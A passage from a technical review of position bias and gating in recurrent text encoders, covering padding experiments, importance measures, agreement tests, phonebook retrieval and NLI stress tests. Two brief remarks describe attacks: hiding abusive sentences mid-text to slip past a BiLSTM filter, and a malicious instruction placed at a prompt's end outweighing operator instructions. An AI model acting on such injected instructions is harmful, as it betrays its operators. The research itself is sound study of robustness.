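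Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation. The researchers tried two standard remedies, randomly dropping connections and penalising large weights, and trained for up to 50 passes instead of 20. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points throughout, but the final-state BiLSTM still had the same problems. In the earlier version of the paper, they also held the word vectors fixed, which left a quarter as many weights to train. The final-state BiLSTM still scored 50.1% on IMDb with the review in the middle.

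That version also contains a task on which the final-state BiLSTM did learn to use the middle. The task was to identify gender from Wikipedia text. Instead of adding sentences, the researchers changed words like "he" and "she" to "they" everywhere except in one part of the text. With gendered pronouns left only in the middle, the accuracies were:

| Training examples | Final state | Mean pooling | Attention | Max pooling |
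|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76.7 | 80.6 | 78.8 | 99.8 |
| 2,000 | 90.5 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 99.9 |
| 5,000 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

A pronoun is a much simpler clue than the sentiment of a review, and the rest of the text may have contained other clues, such as first names. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that recurrent encoders are generally unable to use the middle of a text. The task also suits max pooling particularly well, because one strongly activated word is enough to set the maximum.

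Every text in the padded training set had its review in the same place. When the review was in the middle, the network had no easier examples to learn from, much like the networks that Fan and colleagues trained only on hard sequences. If the training set had also included reviews with padding on only one side, the gates might have learned to keep Wikipedia sentences from overwriting the state. Maini and colleagues did not try this mixture, so it is still unknown whether training alone caused the collapse at 240 words.

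With very little training data, even padding on only one side caused problems if it came before the review. After training on 1,000 padded IMDb reviews, the final-state BiLSTM scored 67.6% with the review at the start and 53.5% with the review at the end. On Yelp the figures were 81.7% and 59.4%. In both collections the gap had almost closed by 5,000 reviews. Maini and colleagues suggest that the model prefers one direction because of where reviewers put their most obvious clues, which differs between IMDb and Yelp. But here both collections favour the same side, so something else probably contributes. One possible cause is the zeros added to the right of shorter texts when they are batched for training. If the forward LSTM also reads those zeros, it does not end exactly on the review, even when the review comes last.

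### Max-attention

Instead of learning one query vector for all texts, max-attention applies max pooling to each text's states and uses the result as the query:

$$q^{k} = \max_{1 \le t \le n} h_t^{k} \qquad\qquad \hat h_t = \frac{h_t}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{\hat h_t \cdot q}}{e^{\hat h_1 \cdot q} + \dots + e^{\hat h_n \cdot q}} \qquad\qquad s = \alpha_1 h_1 + \dots + \alpha_n h_n$$

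Because each state is divided by its length, a word's weight depends on the direction of its state, not its size. A word gets a high weight if its state resembles the combined pattern of the strongest activations in the text. The method adds no parameters to the network. Maini and colleagues hoped that the second look at the prominent words would capture how they relate to one another.

The slides report that max-attention did best in 80% of scenarios, but its lead over ordinary attention is often small. In the final version of the paper, the two differ by at most 0.5 points in the IMDb table above, and attention is ahead on unpadded reviews. Max-attention led more clearly with 1,000 IMDb reviews placed at the end of the text, scoring 77.9% against 74.7%. The earlier version reported larger leads for max-attention and attributed them to the difficulty of learning a good query from few examples.

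Whether the encoder used pooling or its final states mattered far more than which pooling method it used, at least with 10,000 training texts.

### The same test on short texts

If distance causes the collapse, it should be milder on shorter texts. Maini and colleagues repeated the experiment on Amazon reviews and Yahoo! answers of at most 100 words, which averaged about 30 words. When two thirds of the text comes from Wikipedia, an average short review has about 30 unrelated words on each side. A gate of 0.73 would shrink the training signal to about $10^{-4}$ of its original size over those 30 words, compared with about $10^{-25}$ over the 186 words on each side of an average long Amazon review.

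For short Amazon reviews, the accuracies in percent were:

| Training reviews | Final state, no padding | Final state, review in the middle | Mean pooling, middle | Max pooling, middle | Attention, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 17.4 |
| 2,000 | 37.7 | 6.9 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 33.2 |
| 5,000 | 48.6 | 20.3 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 43.9 |
| 10,000 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 46.5 | 47.0 | 49.7 |
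| 25,000 | 61.7 | 51.5 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 55.4 |

With 25,000 training reviews, the final-state BiLSTM reached 51.5% on short reviews, compared with 7.8% on long ones, and was within 4 points of attention. Maini and colleagues conclude that its learning problems are largely absent in short texts. This is fair for the largest training sets, but with 2,000 reviews the BiLSTM was still close to guessing while attention scored 33%, so 30 unrelated words on each side were enough to delay learning considerably.

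The gradual improvement with more data is consistent with a training signal that is weak but eventually takes effect. A hard limit on memory would not change with the number of training examples. When the padding was on one side, the final-state BiLSTM was competitive even with the pooled encoders. For example, when trained on 10,000 short Amazon reviews, each placed at the start of its text, it scored 49.9% and mean pooling scored 46.2%.

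### Measuring the importance of each position

Comparing accuracy with the review in three positions shows only roughly which words the network uses. For more detail, Maini and colleagues replaced a few words at a time with an "unknown" symbol and recorded how much the network's prediction changed. They call this measure normalized word importance.

Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$ for a text $x$, and let $x^{(t)}$ be the same text with the $t$-th block of $k$ consecutive words replaced. The importance of that block is

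$$\delta_t = \big|\log P(y \mid x^{(t)}) - \log P(y \mid x)\big| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{NWI}_t = \frac{\delta_t}{\max_u \delta_u}$$

As an invented example, suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.90. Replacing "dull and far too long" lowers it to 0.60, so $\delta$ is 0.41. Replacing a block about the opening credits lowers it to 0.88, so $\delta$ is 0.02. If the first block has the largest effect in the review, the two blocks score 1 and about 0.06. The researchers then stretched or compressed each text's scores to a common length of 100 positions and averaged them over many texts.

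They replaced words instead of deleting them because deletion would shift all the later words. The block size is a compromise. Replacing one word at a time hardly changes the prediction anywhere, while replacing twenty leaves few blocks to compare, and almost every one affects the prediction. They used blocks of five words for texts of 400 to 500 words and blocks of three for texts of 50 to 60.

For Yahoo! answers without padding, the pooled encoders gave about the same importance to every position, while the final-state BiLSTM gave clearly more to both ends. After training with the answer in the middle, the pooled encoders showed a clear peak in importance there, but the final-state BiLSTM still did not respond to the middle words, which agrees with its accuracy when the answer is in that position.

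The results on short texts show distraction most clearly. With the original text in the middle, the final-state BiLSTM's importance curve had three peaks, one in the middle and one at each end. The network had learned to use the relevant words, but it still responded to Wikipedia sentences that had never helped it in training.

The measure scales the largest effect in each text to 1, so it shows where a network is most sensitive but not how sensitive it is. Even a network that predicts no better than chance can produce tall peaks. The measure can also miss repeated clues, because if a review calls a film awful in five places, removing one of them hardly changes the review.

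Maini and colleagues warn, based on the curves, that someone could get abusive sentences past a BiLSTM filter by hiding them in the middle of a text. They did not test this on a real filter. Their BiLSTMs had a single layer and were trained on at most 25,000 texts, and a filter trained on millions of messages might have learned to use the middle. They also tested only classification, where a few strong words can determine the answer, so the results may not carry over to tasks such as translation, where the output depends on nearly every word.

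### Reading every prefix and suffix both ways

Pooling shortens the path from each word to the output, but the state at each word is still more sensitive to nearby words than to distant ones. Brahma (2019), in *Improved Sentence Modeling using Suffix Bidirectional LSTM*, tried to correct this in the states themselves. An ordinary BiLSTM reads the words before position $i$ forwards and the words after it backwards, so both readings end at word $i$ and favour its neighbours. The SuBiLSTM also reads the suffix (word $i$ and everything after it) forwards to the end of the text, and the prefix backwards to the beginning. These added readings end far from word $i$ and so favour distant words.

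With $p$ for prefix and $s$ for suffix, the state at word $i$ is

$$H_i = \Big[\max\big(\overrightarrow{h}_{p,i},\, \overrightarrow{h}_{s,i}\big)\; ;\; \max\big(\overleftarrow{h}_{p,i},\, \overleftarrow{h}_{s,i}\big)\Big]$$

where the maximum applies to each component separately. The result has the same length as an ordinary BiLSTM state. In the "tied" version, the same LSTM reads prefixes and suffixes in a given direction, so the number of weights is the same too.

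The gains were modest. Accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.3% on SNLI sentence pairs and from 87.8% to 88.2% on spotting paraphrased questions. The largest gain was on a five-way sentiment task, where the tied version raised accuracy from 53.6% to 56.2%. An ordinary two-layer BiLSTM usually gained less, so extra weights do not explain the whole effect.

The method's computing time grows with the square of the text's length. An LSTM reads a 720-word text in 720 steps, but reading all its suffixes separately takes 259,560. Brahma worked with single sentences, which are short enough to make this practical, and did not test padded texts. The method probably would not help much with them. When a review is surrounded by Wikipedia sentences, the additional readings all end on unrelated text, while the two ordinary readings at each review word already end on the review. Max pooling over an ordinary BiLSTM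 can use those two readings with far less computation.

### Noise in the last row of an image

Newer recurrent models show a related weakness when the output comes only from the end of the sequence. Wang and colleagues trained small three-layer networks to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. They turned each 32-by-32-pixel image into a sequence of 1,024 tokens, row by row, and added a special token at the end, whose output they fed to the classifier. At test time they replaced some of the pixels with random noise. The table gives the accuracy in percent of three recurrent models (Mamba, RWKV and H3) and a transformer.

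| Pixels replaced by noise | Mamba | RWKV | H3 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 47.4 | 65.4 | 58.0 |
| First 32 | 65.8 | 46.6 | 65.4 | 44.7 |
| 32 in the middle | 51.5 | 40.5 | 60.3 | 49.8 |
| Last 32 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 56.9 | 53.5 |

Noise in the bottom row of pixels reduced Mamba's accuracy almost to the 10% expected from guessing, while noise in the top row lowered it by less than 2 points. Even ten noisy pixels at the end lowered accuracy to 34.8%. The bottom row is only 3% of the image and seldom shows what the object is, so losing its content can't explain much of the drop. The noise must have disrupted the state that carried the rest of the image, or the way the last token read that state.

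The transformer showed the opposite pattern, losing more from noise in the first row than in the last. Maini and colleagues had argued that transformers don't need pooling because they have no position bias. Their evidence was that the choice of pooling changed a pretrained transformer's IMDb accuracy by only about 0.2 points, but a transformer with another kind of position bias could produce the same result.

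Mamba and the BiLSTM both did badly when all of their reading directions ended on irrelevant input. Mamba reads in only one direction, so noise in the last row was enough, while the final-state BiLSTM reads in two and, given enough training data, failed only with padding at both ends. But the experiments differ in important ways. Wang and colleagues replaced tokens instead of adding them, so the useful pixels stayed where they were. They also trained without noise, so much of the damage may have occurred because the noise was unfamiliar, whereas the BiLSTM failed even after training on padded texts. Random noise may also produce more extreme values than any real pixel, while a Wikipedia sentence consists of ordinary words.

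The output method matters here too. Wang and colleagues note that mean pooling, or a special token in the middle of the sequence, is generally more robust, and that they put the token last to expose the bias. Their theorem about exponential decay covers many models of this type, but H3 lost only 8.5 points from noise in the last row, so the theorem is evidently little help in predicting how severe the effect will be in a particular network.

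In a second attack, Wang and colleagues replaced the first or last part of an image with pixels from another class, such as horses. When a quarter or nearly half of the pixels were replaced, the recurrent models were much more likely to classify the image as a horse if the horse pixels came last, while the transformer was about equally likely to make this mistake in either case. The researchers tested only images, but they reasonably suggest that a recurrent language model might similarly give too much weight to a malicious instruction at the end of a prompt and neglect the operator's instructions at the beginning.

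### Position bias also depends on the task

A recurrent network can also favour what it read first. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained one to read a list of 64 random nouns and then write out all of them in any order. The network recalled the beginning of the list almost perfectly, usually started with the first item, and tended to continue in the original order. T5, a transformer whose encoder reads in both directions, recalled all positions about equally well and was equally likely to start at any of them.

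Salvatore and colleagues attribute the difference to processing strictly from left to right. This explanation is only tentative, because they compared one network of each kind and the two differ in much more than reading direction. Their other experiments make a stronger case that the training task matters. The transformer GPT-2 favoured the end of a list when they trained it to recall only the last few items, and started from the beginning when they trained it to recall the whole list.

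The bias can also change without any new training. In the list-recall tests by Airlangga and colleagues, Falcon Mamba recalled the middle items worst, especially when every sentence used the same verb. Varying the verbs ("Mike loves Sara. Olivier hates Alice.") improved recall of those items. Starting one layer's state with random positive values instead of zeros also helped, possibly because an empty state gives the first items an advantage.

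## Deciding which words to ignore

To ignore a word, an LSTM needs an input gate near 0 and a forget gate near 1. It computes both gates from the current word and its previous state, so it can safely skip a word only if the text so far contains a cue that the word is irrelevant. Grammar often provides such a cue, and LSTMs learn to use it fairly well. An encoder that reads a passage before the question has no such cue, because the question could make almost any word relevant.

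### Signal and noise in one cell component

Suppose one component of the cell holds the value 1, and 200 irrelevant words follow. At each of them the candidate content is +1 or −1 at random, and an input gate of 0.01 lets a hundredth of it through. With a constant forget gate $f$, the signal and the typical size of the noise after $k$ words are

$$\text{signal} = f^{k} \qquad\qquad \text{noise} = 0.01\sqrt{1 + f^2 + f^4 + \dots + f^{2(k-1)}}$$

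| Forget gate | Signal after 200 words | Typical noise | Signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 6.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.9 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

Lowering the forget gate from 1 to 0.99 halves the noise but removes 87% of the signal. The signal is older than any of the noise, so the forget gate has multiplied it more times. A lower constant gate therefore makes the signal-to-noise ratio worse, however many words follow.

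The input gate matters just as much. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the noise with a forget gate of 1 would be 1.4, which is more than the signal. Assuming random signs is also optimistic. If all 200 words pushed the component in the same direction, they would add up to 2 even with an input gate of 0.01, and a long digression on a single topic might do something like that.

Forgetting is useful when a relevant word arrives, because a forget gate near 0 at that word removes all the earlier noise without losing anything relevant. The forget gate should therefore be low at the relevant word and high afterwards, which again requires the network to detect relevance as it reads the word.

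### Forgetting in larger recurrent models

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, compared three recurrent models that forget in different ways, each with 1.3 billion weights. Mamba-2 shrinks its whole state at each token, DeltaNet replaces only the value stored under the current key, and Gated DeltaNet does both. The models had to retrieve one item hidden in filler text, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

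| Hidden item and filler | Length in tokens | Mamba-2 | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass key in repetitive filler | 4,000 | 65.4 | 99.0 | 91.4 |
| The same | 8,000 | 30.4 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Number in real essays | 4,000 | 56.2 | 18.6 | 92.2 |

DeltaNet handles repetitive filler easily because of its update rule. When the same key and value repeat, the stored value is already correct, so the update is close to zero and the noise does not build up. Mamba-2 keeps decaying its state through the filler and loses the pass key. Essays keep adding new content, which DeltaNet cannot clear quickly. The toy calculation would still favour no decay, but it starts with a clean cell, and a fact in the middle of an essay comes after plenty of irrelevant text. Even the combined model fell to 29.6% on essays of 8,000 tokens.

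Gated DeltaNet still uses one number to set both how much of the old value to erase and how much of the new one to write, whereas an LSTM has a separate gate for each. Hatamizadeh and colleagues separated the two in Gated DeltaNet-2, with one erase gate per component of the key and one write gate per component of the value. It did best overall among the recurrent designs they compared, with the clearest advantage in finding facts hidden in long texts.

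### Nouns between a subject and its verb

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must agree with "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer. A network that reads from left to right must keep the subject's plural number in its state and ignore the singular noun. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet", which comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number, an agreement attractor.

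Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained an LSTM with 50 hidden units on about 121,500 Wikipedia sentences. The LSTM read each sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong on only 0.83% of 1.2 million test sentences, most of which were easy. A network that received only the common nouns of each sentence was wrong on 4.2%.

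When no noun stood between subject and verb, the error rate barely rose even at a distance of 15 words. Nouns in between made much more difference:

| Last noun between subject and verb | Errors, singular subject | Errors, plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Same number as the subject | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Attractor | 6.5% | 5.4% |

The errors came from words that resembled the relevant one. Losing information over distance can't explain this pattern, at least over such short stretches. With four attractors the error rate was 17.6%, still far better than guessing.

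The LSTM seems to have relied heavily on function words to tell which nouns to skip. Its error rate was 3.2% on sentences with one attractor and no relative clause. The rate rose to 9.9% with a relative clause that began with a word like "that", as in "The landmarks that this article lists here are", and to 25% when that word was left out.

Training on harder sentences helped a little. When Linzen and colleagues trained only on sentences with at least one noun between the subject and the verb, the error rate on sentences with a single attractor fell from 4.1% to 3.0%.

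### Does the network need to be told about grammar?

Linzen and colleagues also trained a 50-unit LSTM language model only to predict the next word, then tested whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. It did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A much larger language model from Google, with 8,192 units in each of two layers, was still wrong in 28.5% of cases with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting the next word is not enough to teach an LSTM this kind of grammar.

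That conclusion did not hold up well. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, trained a language model with 350 units and tuned it carefully. Jia (2019), in a blog post of the same title, sets its error rates beside those of the earlier model:

| Attractors | Language model, 50 units | Language model, 350 units | Trained on verb number, 50 units |
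|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 7% | 1.3% | under 1% |
| 1 | 33% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 70% | 13.8% | 17.6% |

Google's model failed, which shows that size alone was not enough. Kuncoro and colleagues found that the training text and settings mattered too. Sentences with four attractors are also rare, with only 561 in the whole test set.

The network might have used meaning to choose the verb form. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it would only need to know that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, removed this help by replacing the content words with random ones of the same grammatical form, producing sentences such as "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". In Italian, their LSTM language models chose the right form in 92.1% of ordinary sentences and 85.5% of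 nonsense ones. Italian speakers scored 94.5% and 88.4%. Both the models and the speakers were less accurate when there were more attractors, so intervening nouns somewhat distract people too.

Kuncoro and colleagues noticed that in about 80% of the sentences with several attractors, the subject is the first noun. A network could therefore do well by remembering that noun and ignoring the rest, without any grasp of structure. A control test that broke this link indicated that the LSTM had partly relied on this shortcut. RNN Grammars, recurrent networks that build up the phrases of a sentence as they go, did better on sentences with four attractors, with an error rate of 7.1% in one version.

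### The gates at work

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) set each unit to zero in turn in the English model of Gulordava and colleagues, which has two layers of 650 units. They then tested whether the model still chose the correct verb form. Only two units, one storing plural subjects and the other singular ones, brought accuracy down to about chance on the hard sentences, where a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb. Without the plural unit, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Without the singular unit, accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets the guy" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%.

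Their gates followed nearly the ideal schedule. At the subject, the forget gate dropped, clearing the old content, and the input gate let in the new number. The forget gate then stayed near 1 and the input gate near 0 until the verb, except that the input gate did not close until one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this delay might allow for compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

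Another unit, number 1150, seems to control these gates. Its activity rises while the network is between a subject and its verb and drops right afterwards. Its connections to the two number units are exceptionally strong, and they push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0. The network therefore learned a signal for keeping stored information when it was trained only to predict the next word.

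Ten other units tracked the number of the most recent noun. When the network chose the wrong verb, the two long-range units almost always still held the correct number, so the short-range units may have outweighed them in the output. Lakretz and colleagues describe this only as an informal observation. If it is correct, some errors with attractors occur even though the network has stored the correct number, and better gates would not prevent them.

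### Reading before the question is known

In subject-verb agreement, the subject comes first, so the network can use it to decide which later words to ignore. When a question follows a passage, the network has to read the passage without that guidance. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a long article on Galileo and the question of when he moved to Florence. A model that reads the question first needs to store only one fact, but a model that reads it last has to store every fact in the article, and these may not fit in a state of fixed size.

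They make this precise with a simpler problem. A network reads a set $A$ of tokens, then a set $B$, and must name the token that occurs in both. It has to store $A$ to compare it with $B$, so the memory it needs depends on the size of the first set, and the task should be easier when the smaller set comes first. In their tests with sets of up to 1,024 tokens, a recurrent model called Based did better in that order, and the difference tended to be larger when the model's state was small.

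One remedy is to give the model the passage and the question twice. On the second reading, the model has already seen the question and can select accordingly. This raised accuracy by 11.0 points on average over 16 recurrent language models and six tasks. However, transformers gained almost as much:

| Model, 1.3 billion weights, same training data | Read once | Read twice |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 34.7 | 46.5 |
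| Based | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| Transformer | 47.8 | 57.8 |

A transformer language model also processes the passage before the question, but it can still attend to every word of the passage afterwards, so its 10-point gain from reading twice can't come from relieving a full recurrent state. Most of the benefit of reading twice probably has another cause, and only the extra point or two might be evidence about recurrence.

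### A phonebook with the name given first

Putting the question first only partly solves the selection problem. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models (2024)* tested models with 8 billion weights on a phonebook, a list of names and numbers followed by a request for one person's number. The transformer was nearly perfect on lists of up to 4,096 tokens, while Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 500. Their wrong answers often had several digits in the right places. When the prompt gave the name before the list, both Mamba models improved but still did worse than the transformer.

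In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) investigated why. A model that knows the name in advance needs to keep only one ten-digit number, so lack of memory should not be the problem. They tested two Mamba-2 models, one with 8 billion weights for general text and one with 7.3 billion for code, on two versions of the phonebook. The versions were identical except that one had the word "target" directly before the entry the model had to find.

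That word more than doubled the general model's accuracy on long phonebooks. The name at the start of the prompt had already identified the entry, so the flag only repeated that information right next to the number.

In Mamba, the step size $\Delta_t$ acts as both the forget gate and the input gate. A large value clears old content and writes the current token strongly, while a small one preserves old content and writes little. A step of 0.01 can give a forget gate of 0.99 and an input gate of about 0.01, as in the toy calculation. Mamba therefore needs a small $\Delta_t$ at the tokens of the other entries to ignore them, and a larger one at the digits of the right number to store it.

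Yarden and colleagues first checked whether the number was missing from the state or the model merely failed to retrieve it. They replaced each phone number with one of 20 professions and trained simple classifiers to identify the right profession from the state. With the flag, the classifiers did better and succeeded at earlier layers, so the flag had improved what the model stored.

Next, they ran the model on the flagged and unflagged versions of the same phonebook and swapped the gate values $\Delta_t$ at the ten digits of the target number. Values from the flagged run raised accuracy on the unflagged phonebook almost to the flagged level, and values from the unflagged run lowered accuracy on the flagged phonebook to the unflagged level. Everything else in the prompt stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the gates caused the difference.

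They also multiplied the gate values at those ten digits by a constant. Large factors gave nearly perfect accuracy, and factors below 1 could bring it close to zero. This method isn't a practical fix because it requires knowing in advance where the answer is, but it shows that the state already had enough capacity to store the number.

### Relevance reaches the gates too late

We still need to explain why the model sets these gates badly when the name is already in the prompt. Mamba computes $\Delta_t$ in each layer from the current token's vector in that layer. In the first layer, a digit's vector encodes the digit and a little about its neighbours, but nothing about a name hundreds of tokens earlier. Gates in higher layers can respond to the name only after the recurrent states of lower layers have mixed information about it into the digit's vector.

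Yarden and colleagues measured how many layers this takes by training classifiers at each layer to distinguish the target entry from the others. With the flag, the classifiers could identify the target from the token's vector within one or two layers. Without it, their accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten. The gates' values began to reflect relevance at about the same layer as the vectors, but took roughly another ten layers to do so fully.

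By then, the network has already done much of the important storage. When the researchers swapped the gate values in the first layer, then in the first two, and so on, most of the gain came from the early and middle layers. In some of those layers, the token's vector already identified the target, but the gates did not yet respond to it.

The explanation is convincing for this task, but the task is artificial and both models are versions of Mamba-2. The failure could also come from training. Ordinary text seldom requires a model to search a list for a name it saw hundreds of tokens ago, and training on such searches might make the gates respond earlier. Yarden and colleagues leave open whether training or design causes the failure.

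The delay may matter less for an LSTM, because its gates also receive the previous hidden state. If that state contains the name, the gates in the same layer can respond to it immediately, much as unit 1150 controls the number units in its own layer. No one appears to have run the flag experiment on an LSTM of comparable size, so this comparison is speculative.

### Importance weights from a summarisation model

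Another approach is to learn which words are relevant from a different task. Liu and Yang (2021), in *Enhance Long Text Understanding via Distilled Gist Detector from Abstractive Summarization*, reasoned that a network that writes summaries must already have learned which parts of a text matter. They trained eight summarisation networks on news articles. Each had a BiLSTM encoder and a decoder with attention, so each word of the summary had a set of attention weights over the words of the article. Averaging these weights over the summary gives each word in the article a single importance score.

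They then trained a smaller network, the Gist Detector, to predict these scores from the text alone. It consists of a BiLSTM and a self-attention layer, in which the words of the text exchange information. For a new text, it produces weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that sum to one, and the system adds a weighted sum of the states to the usual final-state encoding $s$:

$$s' = \tfrac{1}{2}\, s + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t h_t$$

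The test was classification on 16 collections of reviews. As a control, Liu and Yang also added the same structure without the training on summaries. The accuracies in percent were:

| Collection | BiLSTM, final states | Same structure, no summary training | Gist Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 | 82.4 | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| IMDb film reviews | 79.8 | 81.2 | 88.1 |
| Kitchen products | 82.1 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
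| MR film reviews | 76.1 | 76.5 | 78.2 |

An average gain of 2.2 points came with the structure alone, which gives the classifier a direct route to every word and adds weights. Training on summaries added another 3.6 points, for a total of 5.8. Some of that 3.6 could come from general knowledge of English learned from the news articles, since the control had no comparable extra data.

The Gist Detector also helped a network rewrite reviews of 70 to 150 words with the opposite sentiment. The network first compresses each review into a single vector. For Amazon reviews, the share of nouns naming particular things that the network kept rose from 31.4% to 47.6%, apparently because more of the vector went to content worth keeping.

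The method selects among the encoder's states after the encoder has read the whole text, and it doesn't change the encoder's gates. It therefore can't restore a word's information once it has faded from a final state, but it can use the state at that word directly, as pooling does. Liu and Yang did not test it on reviews padded with Wikipedia sentences. A detector trained on news might even select the encyclopedia facts over the reviewer's opinions.

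In question answering, the gains were smaller. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 48.7% to 50.3% on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and from 58.8% to 59.5% on SearchQA, which pairs questions with search results. The detector helped more with choosing a passage to read, raising the share of relevant passages ranked first on TriviaQA from 43.4% to 49.1%. It computes a passage's weights without using the question, and the answer may well be in a detail that no summary would mention.

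## Sentence pairs padded with empty phrases

A random Wikipedia sentence has content that a network might mistake for evidence. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) instead padded sentence pairs with empty phrases such as "and true is true". Twenty such words lowered the accuracy of a BiLSTM by about 20 points and that of a system without recurrence by 15 points, so recurrence can't be the whole explanation.

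### Phrases that leave the label unchanged

In sentence-pair inference, the first sentence is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. The correct label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral otherwise. Let $p$ be the premise, $h$ the hypothesis and $T$ a statement that is true in every situation. Then "$p$ and $T$" is true in exactly the same situations as $p$, and the same goes for $h$, so

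$$(p \wedge T \Rightarrow h) \iff (p \Rightarrow h) \iff (p \Rightarrow h \wedge T)$$

The same reasoning applies to contradiction and neutral pairs. If a system labels a pair correctly and then changes its answer when $T$ is added, the new answer is an error.

Naik and colleagues built three "distraction tests" on this principle. We can illustrate them with the invented premise "The bakery had sold all its bread by noon" and the hypothesis "The bakery sold some bread".

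| Test | Changed sentence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length mismatch | Premise | "The bakery had sold all its bread by noon", followed by "and true is true" five times |
| Word overlap | Hypothesis | "The bakery sold some bread and true is true" |
| Negation | Hypothesis | "The bakery sold some bread and false is not true" |

The word overlap test reduces the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, hence its name.

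The pairs came from MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 pairs in ten genres of written and spoken English. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes the collection. Its premises average 22.3 words, so the length mismatch test nearly doubles their length. Only five of the genres have training pairs, and the accuracies below are for "matched" test pairs, which come from those five. Results on the other genres were very similar.

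Naik and colleagues checked whether the padding might confuse people too by asking three annotators to label padded pairs. Their labels agreed with the official ones in 91% of cases for word overlap and 85% for length mismatch. The paper gives no figure for negation. Individual annotators agree with the official label on 88.7% of ordinary MultiNLI pairs, so the padding seems to have made little difference to people.

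### Six systems on the padded pairs

Naik and colleagues tested four strong systems and two baselines. *Shortcut-Stacked Sentence Encoders for Multi-Domain Inference* (Nie and Bansal, 2017) stacked three BiLSTM layers and applied max pooling to the top one. *Recurrent Neural Network-Based Sentence Encoder with Gated Attention for Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) also stacked three layers, but joined the results of mean pooling, max pooling and a form of attention. *Refining Raw Sentence Representations for Textual Entailment Recognition via Attention* (Balazs, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2017) used a single layer, with mean pooling followed by attention. The fourth system was the max-pooled BiLSTM of Conneau and colleagues. The bag-of-words baseline adds up the word vectors.

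| System | How it forms the sentence vector | No padding | Length mismatch | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BiLSTM | One layer, mean pooling | 70.2 | 49.7 | 57.0 | 51.4 |
| Nie and Bansal | Three layers, max pooling | 74.2 | 48.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Three layers, mean and max pooling, attention | 73.7 | 63.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 |
| Balazs and colleagues | One layer, mean pooling, then attention | 71.3 | 48.6 | 53.7 | 49.5 |
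| Conneau and colleagues | One layer, max pooling | 70.3 | 58.7 | 50.0 | 46.8 |
| Bag of words | Sum of word vectors, no recurrence | 63.5 | 48.0 | 53.6 | 43.7 |

Guessing would score about 33%. None of the systems uses final-state encoding, so the collapse that Maini and colleagues found when reviews were in the middle of a text cannot be the cause here.

The fall of the bag-of-words system is the most informative result in the table. If $e_w$ is the vector of word $w$, the length mismatch padding changes the premise vector $u$ to

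$$u' = u + 5\,(e_{\text{and}} + 2\,e_{\text{true}} + e_{\text{is}})$$

The added vector is the same for every pair. Subtracting it would recover $u$ exactly, so the padding has destroyed no information about the premise. The classifier fails because all its premise vectors have shifted in a way that did not occur in training. A mean-pooled BiLSTM has a similar problem, as it did with unfamiliar Wikipedia sentences.

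The number of added words also explains little of the drop in accuracy. Adding four words to the hypothesis lowered the accuracy of Nie and Bansal's system by 27 points, slightly more than adding twenty words to the premise did. When Naik and colleagues misspelt one word of the hypothesis, that system's accuracy fell to 51.1%, while the plain BiLSTM's fell only to 65.0%. Nie and Bansal's system may be fragile to anything unfamiliar, whatever the length of the text.

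No pooling method protects against padding in all three tests. The plain BiLSTM, which uses mean pooling, and the one by Conneau and colleagues, which uses max pooling, both have a single layer and almost the same accuracy without padding. Max pooling lost less accuracy than mean pooling when the padding was in the premise (12 points against 21), but more when it was in the hypothesis (20 against 13). Nie and Bansal's system, which also uses max pooling, had the largest loss of all the systems on length mismatch.

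### Why one BiLSTM held up better

The system of Chen and colleagues lost only 10 points on length mismatch. Naik and colleagues suggest that its attention helps it to focus on the relevant parts of the sentence. This "gated attention" takes each word's weight from the size of the LSTM's own input gate at that word:

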